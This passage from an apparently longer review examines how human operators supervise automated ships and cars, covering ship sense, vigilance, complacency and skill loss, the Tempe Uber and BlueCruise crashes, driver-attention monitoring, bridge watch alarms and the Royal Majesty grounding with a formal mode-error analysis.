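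Experts also observe selectively. According to Rasmussen and Lind, skilled operators have firm expectations about the state of the system and look only for signs that could confirm or disprove them, and only when they have doubts. Ship pilots, the local navigators who guide vessels in and out of port, do something similar. For *From Ship to Shore*, Sharma, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) interviewed six pilots who were training to do this work from a shore station in a Scandinavian port. One described using checkpoints in a long turn. If the ship reaches a checkpoint too early or too late, he changes the rate of turn. Judging a deviation from what he expected takes much less effort than working out the ship's whole motion afresh.

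A person, a computer and the system's designer can share the steps of a decision. A Waymo car detects its own difficulty and asks a question, a human agent often identifies the situation, and the software evaluates the answer and plans the movement. The agent's part is important because Rasmussen and Lind thought that identifying the state of the system was the step most often critical in supervisory control. Agents at May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, may come in at a later step. According to the company's letter to Senator Markey, they can suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes, which may go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. An agent who approves a plan has to judge it without having taken the steps that led to it.

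Rasmussen and Lind presented the ladder as a map of possible routes. It does not predict which route a person will take. That choice depends on the person's know-how and on how familiar the situation seems.

### Ship sense

Seafarers use the term "ship sense" for their feel for how a ship is responding to its rudder, the wind and the water. In *Ship sense*, Prison surveyed working mariners, who considered their sense of acceleration and balance almost as important as vision. Prison also remarked that very few seafarers can explain what ship sense is or how they acquired it. The later *Ship sense* by Prison, Dahlman and Lundh, based on interviews with eight master mariners, describes ship handling as a search for harmony between the ship and its environment. The mariners drew on spatial awareness, experience, knowledge of the particular ship's inertia, and their instruments.

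The pilots in Sharma and colleagues' study gave examples of what they would miss ashore. One said that a pilot on board notices a rise in the wind immediately, while a pilot ashore needs time to understand what has happened. The same pilot also forms an early opinion of each ship. If it is hard to steer, he suspects a small rudder and expects trouble later in the passage. In the hierarchy, he moves from the ship's response down to its physical form, then predicts how it will behave in the next narrow turn. He thought a pilot ashore would find this harder.

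Another pilot said that when something looks odd on a remote screen, he cannot look out of the window to find out whether he is making a mistake or the data are wrong. A third pilot deals with such doubts about the data by calling the ship's captain or watch officer, but the operator of an uncrewed ship has nobody on board to call.

Engineers lose at least as much when they move ashore. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) drew on observations and interviews involving 44 maritime professionals, 17 of them engineers or technical experts. Man and Persson work for ABB, which supplies electrical and automation systems for ships. Engineers said they rely on unusual sounds and smells, such as the smell of burning insulation, to find developing faults before any alarm goes off. At one shore centre, engineers spent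 a good deal of time working out with the crew what had been happening on board.

Christiansen (2025), in *Human Expertise as Technology*, collected more detailed cases from a group interview with three Norwegian chief engineers. They or their colleagues had found three faults by ear that the monitoring system missed at first: a faulty gearbox bearing, a missing tooth on a thruster's gear wheel and a failing air compressor. The crews acted on all three and greatly reduced the damage. In a fourth case, a chief engineer heard a faulty inlet valve but decided not to intervene, and the engine broke down completely. One engineer checked the ventilation by how much force it took to open the engine-room door, which changed with the air pressure. Another was far from the engine room as his ship approached port when he noticed that the vibration "didn't feel right". The speed regulator had stuck at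 full throttle, and he telephoned the bridge seconds before the mate there noticed.

Christiansen summarised the engineers' account of detection by sound in a formula:

V = Q × ΔS/Δt

Here V is the value of the detection function, Q is the observer's relative experience, and ΔS/Δt is how fast the sound's spectrum is changing. The formula implies that even an expert may miss a fault that develops slowly. It also implies that a microphone could help detect faults, provided the sounds being compared were recorded at similar engine loads. Christiansen suggests the formula as a summary of what the engineers said, and did not fit it to measurements.

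Sending more data ashore would restore only part of what a remote operator loses. A screen can show the rate of turn accurately, but an officer on board can feel the ship turn while looking at something else. A pilot in Sharma and colleagues' study described checking a number every five seconds and felt that he was not using all his skills. In Rasmussen's terms, the ship's motion is a signal that directly supports skilled action, but on a screen it becomes a reading that the operator has to remember to check.

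*Seeking Harmony in Shore-based Unmanned Ship Handling* (Man, Lundh and Porathe, 2021) reports similar concerns from ten master-mariner students. The students said that on board the "body reacted quicker than the instruments". They expected much more information ashore but thought it would be harder to tell what mattered. They also expected to be less stressed, and perhaps too relaxed. None of them had served as a ship's officer, and the researchers acknowledged that some may have seen uncrewed ships as a threat to their careers.

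All these studies rely on what seafarers report, and none measures how much worse people perform without the cues. The engineers' stories are also mostly successes, so they do not show how often an engineer hears something odd and finds nothing wrong, or how many faults the monitoring system catches first. They still show that people can notice some serious faults before the installed sensors raise an alarm. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) expects remote operators to depend more on their technology because they lack physical cues.

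### Tacit knowledge of traffic and rules

With time at sea, people also learn how other ships are likely to behave. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully state it. Eklund's (2024) study of maritime pilot training, *Tacit Knowledge*, found such knowledge hard to formalise because it is personal and takes a long time to develop.

Some of an operator's knowledge fills gaps in the written rules. The collision regulations require every ship to proceed at a safe speed but give no figure. For *Safe Vessel Operations*, Dreyer interviewed eight Norwegian navigators about how they interpret this rule, because the designers of an autonomous ship have to turn it into something software can apply. A remote operator who supervises that software needs an understanding similar to the navigators' to recognise when a legal speed is unwise.

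Navigators also need to foresee what other ships will do. *Resilience on the seven seas* reports a ship-simulator study of six pilots and two other professional mariners, in which the experts pictured where nearby ships might go next. To do this, navigators need a mental model of other people's intentions as well as of their own ship. The navigators in Man and Persson's study doubted that collision-avoidance software could yet interpret ambiguous traffic as an experienced mariner does.

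A remote operator may also apply knowledge of one ship to another. Man and Persson's participants repeatedly described this "carryover effect" as a risk for staff who supervise several vessels. The operator's mental model may be accurate for one ferry but wrong for another that has a different battery charge and different traffic around it.

Today's remote pilots learned their trade on board, but their successors may not. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, includes ship sense among the skills that operators may lose when they seldom intervene. Operators who have never been to sea would not have it in the first place. Man and colleagues' students raised the question of who should do the job. In some of the discussion they assumed it would be experienced seafarers, but one comment favoured computer engineers because the work consists of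 monitoring ships through computers. Computer engineers might diagnose a failed data link faster than seafarers, but they would find it harder to tell that a ship was responding strangely to its rudder.

### Verbal protocols as evidence

Rasmussen's account depends heavily on what people said while they worked. Rasmussen and Lind acknowledged the limits of this evidence, writing that the analysis of operators' protocols "did not reveal much of the human information processes". People said what they had observed, what state they thought the system was in and what they meant to do. Rasmussen derived the states of knowledge in the decision ladder from these statements. People did not say how they got from one state of knowledge to the next, and an observer cannot infer this from their actions when they perform well. Rasmussen therefore turned to reports of errors, on the grounds that mental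 mechanisms become visible when people fail to adapt.

Psychologists have found good reasons to be cautious about self-reports. In an experiment described by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to as they do a task, but are much less reliable when they explain afterwards why they did it.

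This distinction favours Rasmussen's protocols over most of the maritime studies, because his operators and technicians spoke as they worked, while the pilots and engineers were mainly recalling or imagining. But thinking aloud captures only what a person is attending to, so it works best for knowledge-based reasoning and poorly for ship sense, which seafarers can hardly describe. Christiansen's three engineers had an advantage because they were all lecturers and used to explaining their thinking, but this may also have made their methods sound more orderly than a typical engineer's.

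Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording people during ordinary work. *What is your Intention* analysed radio conversations in which ships' officers agreed how to avoid each other. The officers were not explaining themselves to a researcher, and what they left unsaid shows what each assumed the other knew. The method can capture only knowledge that people need to negotiate aloud, so it would miss the knowledge an engineer uses when listening to a bearing.

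Another difficulty is that the five levels match those engineers use when they design a system, as Rasmussen and Lind noted. Operators learn from engineers' manuals and diagrams, so they may talk in these terms whether or not their memories are organised that way. The protocols show that people can move between such descriptions and find it useful to do so, but they are weaker evidence that everyone carries a five-level model in their head.

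The hierarchy also describes the ship or the taxi, so even if it does not represent how operators think, designers can use it to check whether a display covers every level at which an operator may have to act. Asking a particular operator for a prediction is a safer way to find out what they believe than asking for a description. An officer who can say what the rudder will do if the second pump fails has a working model of that part of the ship, and analysts can formally compare such predictions with how the machine behaves.

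## Failures of monitoring and manual skill

An officer who fully understands the steering gear can still run a ship aground by failing to keep watch. Monitoring an automatic system is largely skill-based work. Experienced drivers glance at the road, and experienced officers scan the radar, without deciding to do so each time. This routine fails when the operator's attention drifts or they skip a check. They may then have to steer or brake in a hurry, and do it late or clumsily.

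Four mechanisms can produce these failures. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines during a long watch. People check reliable automation less often, which psychologists call complacency. Dull work makes people drowsy, and manual skills fade without practice. An accident report may attribute the first three to inattention, but they need different remedies. A break can restore vigilance, for instance, but it won't change a driver's belief that the car doesn't need supervision.

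### Decline of vigilance

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, measured this decline in the 1940s because the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and had to press a key whenever it jumped a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge quoted comes from this kind of research.

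In Mackworth's clock test, volunteers watched a pointer for occasional double jumps. Most of the decline in detection came early, so shortening a watch from four hours to two would not prevent it. The volunteers had nothing else to look at and no reason to care about the pointer, so the test is a fair model of a night watch in open water but a poor model of city driving.

### Complacency

Complacency arises when an operator has other things to do. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported two experiments in which 40 people worked on a simulated flight. In the first, they kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, sometimes missing a fault. People whose automation was constantly reliable noticed about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose automation alternated between high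 and low reliability. In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people caught nearly all the failures. Evidently they could monitor the gauges, but when busy they attended to the tasks that seemed to need it.

In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers checked the speedometer less often when the automation was on, which is reasonable if the car is holding its speed. Other changes in gaze are harder to justify. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises earlier studies of hands-off Level 2 driving, in which people's gaze wandered more widely and they looked less at the centre of the road and at places where hazards might appear.

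The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, lent people Volvos with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month of use.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes an analysis of 29 drivers in three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, on than off. Two groups became more distracted over the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start and did not change. The published paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, calls this immediate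 increase unexpected.

The third group had newer software with improved attention reminders, but the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways for this group, so the study could not show whether the software made a difference. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they tended to use it on easy stretches of road, some of the extra distraction may have been due to the easier driving rather than the automation.

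### Why reliability makes monitoring worse

Suppose a car's automation fails without warning once in 5,000 hours. A driver who checks on it every ten seconds makes 360 checks an hour, or 1.8 million for each failure. If the driver uses the system for 300 hours a year, the average wait for a failure is almost 17 years. The driver finds nothing wrong on nearly every check, and so learns from experience to see checking as a waste of effort.

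Driving without a failure is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the automation failed on average once in 100 hours, a driver would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 hours, about a year of driving, without a failure. A driver therefore cannot use a failure-free first year to tell a system that is safe to ignore from one that fails fifty times as often.

Rare hazards are also harder to recognise when people do look. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites two laboratory studies in its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). People needed only about a quarter to half a second of video to judge 80% of driving scenes correctly when half of the scenes contained a hazard. When only 1% did, people who saw brief clips missed 57% of the hazards.

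Signal detection theory helps explain this. If a proportion p of scenes contain a hazard, someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should report one only when what they see is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely with a hazard as without one. That ratio is 1 when half the scenes contain a hazard, and 99 when only 1% do. A driver should accept much weaker evidence, because missing a stopped car is far worse than braking needlessly. But people seem to adjust to how often hazards occur, whether or not they should.

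Better automation can therefore leave its users no safer until it becomes very reliable. If it fails once in 100 hours and the driver misses 5% of the failures, 0.5 failures go unnoticed in every 1,000 hours. If engineers make it ten times more reliable but the driver starts to miss 57% of the failures, the rate rises slightly to 0.57. At one failure in 5,000 hours, however, the rate is only 0.2 even if the driver misses every failure. These rates are illustrative, but the most dangerous automation may be the kind that works well enough for the driver to stop paying attention and still fails fairly often.

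### Drowsiness

A drowsy operator may be unable to keep watching despite wanting to. There is less evidence that automation itself causes drowsiness than that it causes complacency. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites work by Merat and colleagues in which drivers' fatigue rose with the level of automation. At sea, the European research project HORIZON put experienced officers through a week of simulated watches and reported in 2012 that some had fallen asleep on the bridge. Night work and broken sleep were important causes, so automation was not solely responsible. It may contribute by removing the small tasks that would have kept a tired officer awake.

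Automation can also disable drowsiness detection. In the Ford model that the NTSB examined, the driver-facing camera can detect distraction but not drowsiness. A separate feature detects drowsiness from the driver's steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

### Loss of manual skill

The best measurements of skill decay come from airline pilots. Ebbatson and colleagues tested 66 of them in 2010 and found that those who had recently flown more by hand controlled the aircraft differently and, on some measures, better. In 2014, Casner and colleagues gave 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots simulator tasks with less and less automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

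These results qualify Bainbridge's argument that manual skill deteriorates when automation replaces practice. Well-learned movements seem to last fairly well, while the thinking that goes with them fades sooner. However, airline pilots usually still land by hand, which may be enough to preserve the movements. A ship's officer who leaves the steering to the autopilot for months does not get that regular practice.

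Automation can also disturb control within minutes, long before a skill decays. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks that link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who had just taken over from automatic steering swerved further and came closer to hitting it than those who had been steering all along. Practice on other days would not necessarily prevent this, because the driver still has to pick up the feel of the car when taking over.

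### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, and an operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene. Uber's procedures told her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

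The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reaches about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between an unknown object and a vehicle, and the software predicts no collision | Looking down |
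| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The software finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software finds a bicycle directly ahead and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking is still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
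| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 after impact | Travelling at 37 mph | Brakes |

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

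The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The car travelled nearly 100 metres during her last long look down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

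The record makes the other three mechanisms less likely. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The operator's longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came only about a quarter of an hour into the drive, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit the woman. That is early for a decline in vigilance. Her reactions were also quick. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automation disengaged with an audible alert, and she took control within three seconds. Just before the crash, she looked up and turned the wheel about a second later.

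The operator had some reason to expect that nothing would happen, because Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had also weakened its own precautions. It had reduced the crew of each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the recordings of its operators. It had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

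### The BlueCruise crashes

Uber's operator was a paid employee in an experimental car, whereas the drivers in two crashes in early 2024 owned ordinary Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both hit stationary vehicles while using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera on the steering column tracks where they look. The NTSB published its final report on both crashes in March 2026.

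In San Antonio, Texas, the driver of a Ford, following navigation directions to a charging station, hit a stopped Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The camera system had warned the Ford driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for a total of 4 seconds and glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each.

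The system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It issued a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Yet he had spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking elsewhere. An earlier simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, suggests that longer glances away from the road slow a driver's response to hazards. People driving manually took about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, and about 2 seconds after looking for more than 1.6 seconds. Only the longer glances led to collisions.

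In Philadelphia eight days later, another driver was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. The camera system recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash, but an image from two seconds before it shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

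Neither car braked. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because false alarms could cause sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this, though it told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times. A driver who had seen the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic could easily assume that it would also stop for a parked car.

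The NTSB found overreliance on automation in both crashes. The evidence is much stronger for San Antonio, where the driver was sober, knew the system and had a clear view. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and investigators did not interview her. She might have crashed even without BlueCruise. Two crashes also cannot show how much partial automation raises or lowers overall risk, especially since the NTSB believes carmakers fail to report many crashes involving these systems.

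### Attention reminders and driver monitoring

Carmakers use reminders to counter complacency, and drivers learn how to satisfy them. In a second study that IIHS described in 2024, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only by checking whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Around half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

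Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64% because the drivers had learned to respond in time. In the seconds around each reminder, they also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often. Judged only by escalated warnings, the drivers would have seemed to improve, although they were paying less attention. The study is small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked a driver out, so the percentages may not be typical of Tesla owners.

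A camera's attention check is harder for a driver to pass than a steering sensor's, and designers can make the camera's rules stricter than Ford's. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, expects a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded this limit.

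*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera system that used both this rule and a five-second limit on single glances. Forty-five people drove a simulated city commute five times, a day or two apart. For 22 drivers, the automation worked perfectly until the end. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times on every drive, and each time the car told them to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, the automation did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier without warning. At the normal speed, the driver had 5.8 seconds from the sign to the barrier.

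Drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives. By that measure, their monitoring did not get worse. Nevertheless, 19 of the 22 drivers with the faultless system intervened only after passing the sign or not at all. Eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the barrier, a common threshold for a serious conflict, and two of those eight hit it. Of the 23 drivers who had met announced system limits, 15 passed the sign before acting, four came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the barrier and one hit it.

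A driver can look at a barrier and still expect the car to deal with it, so looking at the road is not enough. The drivers who had practised taking over reacted significantly faster, which suggests that occasional interventions help people stay involved. The comparison is imperfect because Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies months apart and did not assign people to them at random. They also did not test anyone driving manually, so nobody knows how many manual drivers would have missed the sign too. Most participants were young men, whose habits may differ from other drivers'.

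Many cars on the road have weaker systems than the one in this experiment. IIHS thinks a car should begin to slow down within 35 seconds if its driver ignores every warning. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, seven systems failed to combine two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within the first 15 seconds.

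Drivers seem willing to accept cameras that monitor their attention. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten owners with Subaru's camera-based system keep it on most or all of the time. Most owners believe it makes them safer, though a survey cannot establish whether it does.

### Bridge watch alarms

Ships have a simpler device for the same purpose. Since 2011, the IMO has required new ships of 150 gross tonnage and above to carry a bridge navigational watch alarm system, and it later extended the rule to older ships. The officer has to reset a timer, by pressing a button or in some other way, at an interval the master sets between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer does not respond, a light flashes on the bridge. An alarm sounds there 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds a second alarm calls the master or another officer.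 If nobody responds, a third alarm usually alerts more of the crew 90 seconds later.

The bridge watch alarm is meant for an officer who has fallen asleep, collapsed or left the bridge. It does little about complacency, because an officer watching a film can press the reset button on time, just as Tesla's drivers nudged the wheel. Some ships use motion detectors to reset the timer, and a person dozing in a chair may move enough to trigger them.

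The alarm's interval also matters. At 16 knots, a ship covers 3.2 nautical miles in 12 minutes, which is more clear water than an officer can count on in a fjord. Early on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore in the Trondheim Fjord in Norway and stopped a few metres from a house. Nobody was hurt. The officer on watch told police that he had been alone on the bridge and had fallen asleep. A second person on lookout might have noticed within seconds that he was asleep, whereas an alarm on its shortest setting would have taken three minutes to sound.

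A watch alarm also has to be switched on to work. In October 2017, the cargo ship Ruyter ran aground on Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland, with nobody on the bridge. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the master, who had been keeping the watch alone, had left the bridge, and that the watch alarm was off. The IMO's standard lets only the master control the alarm, to stop a tired junior officer from disabling it, but that safeguard cannot work when the master is keeping the watch.

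## Misread modes and wrongly applied rules

An alert operator watching the right instruments can still misapply a good rule, because every rule holds only under certain conditions. Moving a lever to the right turns a ship to the right only while the lever controls the steering. A steady position on the chart shows that the ship is on track only while something is measuring that position.

An operator who is wrong about the state of the automation makes a mode error, an action that suits a different state from the one the automation is in. Automation makes these errors more likely because the same control or display may work differently in different modes, and because a system may change mode without a command. An operator can also be wrong about the scene outside, as when a remote agent misreads a video picture. Here too, the operator applies a rule that does not fit the actual situation,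 even if they understand the machine well.

### Why people notice confirming signs first

People often test a belief by looking for what they would see if it were true. In 1960, the British psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which also fitted. The actual rule was that the numbers increase. Only six people got it right the first time they announced an answer. People cannot learn which rule is correct by trying more sets that fit both their guess and the real rule.

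Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this way of testing is often sensible. Someone looking for something rare will do better searching where they expect it than checking everywhere else. The method fails when the expected sign would also appear if the belief were false.

Several features of supervisory work make contrary signs easy to miss. The operator knows when and where to look for an expected sign, but a contrary one can appear anywhere. Some contrary signs are absences, such as a buoy that does not appear, so nothing draws attention to them. Those the operator does notice usually have an innocent explanation. Automation adds a display that shows the system's interpretation of events clearly and continuously, which can make a few odd lights on the horizon seem like weak evidence by comparison.

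### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. A satellite receiver supplied the ship's position to an autopilot, which kept it on a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. According to NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. In this mode, the receiver could not detect that the wind and sea were pushing the ship west.

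The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island the following night, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt. The error had built up over about 33 hours, at an average of about half a knot. At 14 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot changes a ship's path by only 2 degrees, which nobody on the bridge would notice by eye.

The officers had learned from experience how to tell when the receiver was unreliable. It had sometimes lost its signal before, which the crew called "chopping". When this happened, the position jumped, the map on the radar screen moved erratically, and the autopilot usually sounded its position-fix alarm. The officers therefore took a steady map and a silent alarm as signs that the position was good, a rule that had worked for as long as any of them had served on the ship.

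The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This check could detect a sudden jump in the receiver's position. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log. They agreed almost exactly as both gradually became wrong, so the alarm did not sound.

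The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp and then continuously displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite solution. But the letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them, although they had been reading coordinates from that receiver every hour to plot the ship's position on the chart. The plotting was supposed to be a check on the automation, but it was not independent because the automation used the same receiver.

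A second radio-navigation receiver, which used land stations, was working and showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found that their positions differed by about a mile. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them, since the officers should not have missed a difference that grew throughout the voyage.

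At about 18:45, the chief officer was expecting a buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He mistook a radar target for it because the target appeared at about the expected time, bearing and distance. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the one he expected. His reasoning was better than it looks in hindsight, because a ship that far off track would not normally pick up a buoy where one was expected. The NTSB thought the match was probably a coincidence.

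The buoys' lights would have shown which one the ship was passing, because the entrance buoy flashed four times every 20 seconds and the wreck buoy flashed every 2.5 seconds. The chief officer could not see the buoy in the glare of the setting sun, and thought he did not need to because the displays agreed. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. He did not tell the master, or the second officer who relieved him at 20:00, that he had identified it only by radar, so both took his inference as fact.

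During his watch, the second officer received several signs that the ship was off course. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The next buoy in the lanes never appeared, and a lookout later reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did not act on them. When the master asked about the missing buoy, the second officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

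An illustrative calculation shows why he might explain away each sign. Suppose he began the watch with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the displayed position was badly wrong, and each contrary sign was 20 times as likely if the position was wrong as if it was right. The red lights would raise the odds to 1 to 50, so he could still reasonably believe the display. The missing buoy would raise them to 2 to 5, and the discoloured water to 8 to 1 in favour of an error. An officer who dismisses each sign before the next arrives starts again from 1 to 1,000 each time. Even at 1 to 50, a glance at the other receiver would have been worth the few seconds it took.

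The master visited the bridge twice that evening, and both times he checked the plotted positions and the radar map. Both relied on the receiver, and the officers' belief in it had shaped their reports of the buoys, so his sources appeared to confirm one another but were not independent. The echo sounder could have given him independent evidence, but its shallow-water alarm was still on the zero setting that the crew used in port. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

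The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. These factors are hard to separate. The second officer was responsible for his lie, but he told it because he trusted a display that did not show the change.

### A formal test of the user's model

Designers can look for this kind of trap before a system goes into service. In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a method that compares a machine with the user's simpler model of it, and illustrated it with an airliner's autopilot. The method starts with two state diagrams. One shows the machine's modes and the events that move it between them. The other shows the user's model of these, which analysts can take from a manual, a training course or the users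 themselves. Analysts also list the distinctions that matter for the task. For example, an officer needs to know whether a receiver is using any satellites, but not which ones.

The analyst then combines the diagrams and tracks pairs of states, one for the machine and one for the user's model. Both start in the same mode. For each possible next event, the analyst moves the machine to its new mode, and moves the user's model only if the user would perceive the event and the model includes it. The analyst repeats this step for each new pair until no more appear. If the search reaches a pair whose states differ in a way that matters, the user can be misled. The search also finds cases where the user is right about the current mode but would be wrong about what the next event does.

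The Royal Majesty's receiver is simple enough to analyze by hand, since it has only two modes, satellite and dead reckoning. The officers' mental model also has two states, a reliable satellite position and an unreliable one, but the alarm and the jumping map trigger the switch between them.

| Event | Receiver | Officer's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship sails with a good signal | Satellite | Reliable | Yes |
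| The signal breaks up, the position jumps and the alarm sounds | Dead reckoning | Unreliable | Yes |
| The signal returns and the map steadies | Satellite | Reliable | Yes |
| The signal stops cleanly and no alarm sounds | Dead reckoning | Reliable | No |

The search finds the disagreement one step from the start, because the signal can stop cleanly at any time. It also shows that the officer's usual work, such as plotting another position or watching the map, does not resolve the disagreement. If the signal comes back, the disagreement ends without the officer ever learning of it. Something like this seems to have happened on the first afternoon, when the ship's records show the receiver recovering for a few minutes before it lost the satellites for good.

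The test can also help to decide whether to change the training or the equipment. If the company had taught its officers that a silent alarm does not prove the receiver is using satellites, they would have known that either mode was possible. They still could not have told which from the central console, because it looked the same in both, and would have had to walk to the chart room to check. An alarm that sounded at every loss of signal until somebody silenced it would have updated the officer's model when the receiver changed mode, removing the disagreement from the table.

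The autopilot had a similar problem. The receiver labelled its positions as satellite data in both modes, and marked them as invalid when it was using dead reckoning. The autopilot's designers had not expected a satellite receiver to send any other kind of position, so their software did not check for the mark. In effect, they had designed the autopilot around a model of the receiver that had only one of its two modes. An analyst could have found this by running the same search on the two machines, with the autopilot in the user's place.

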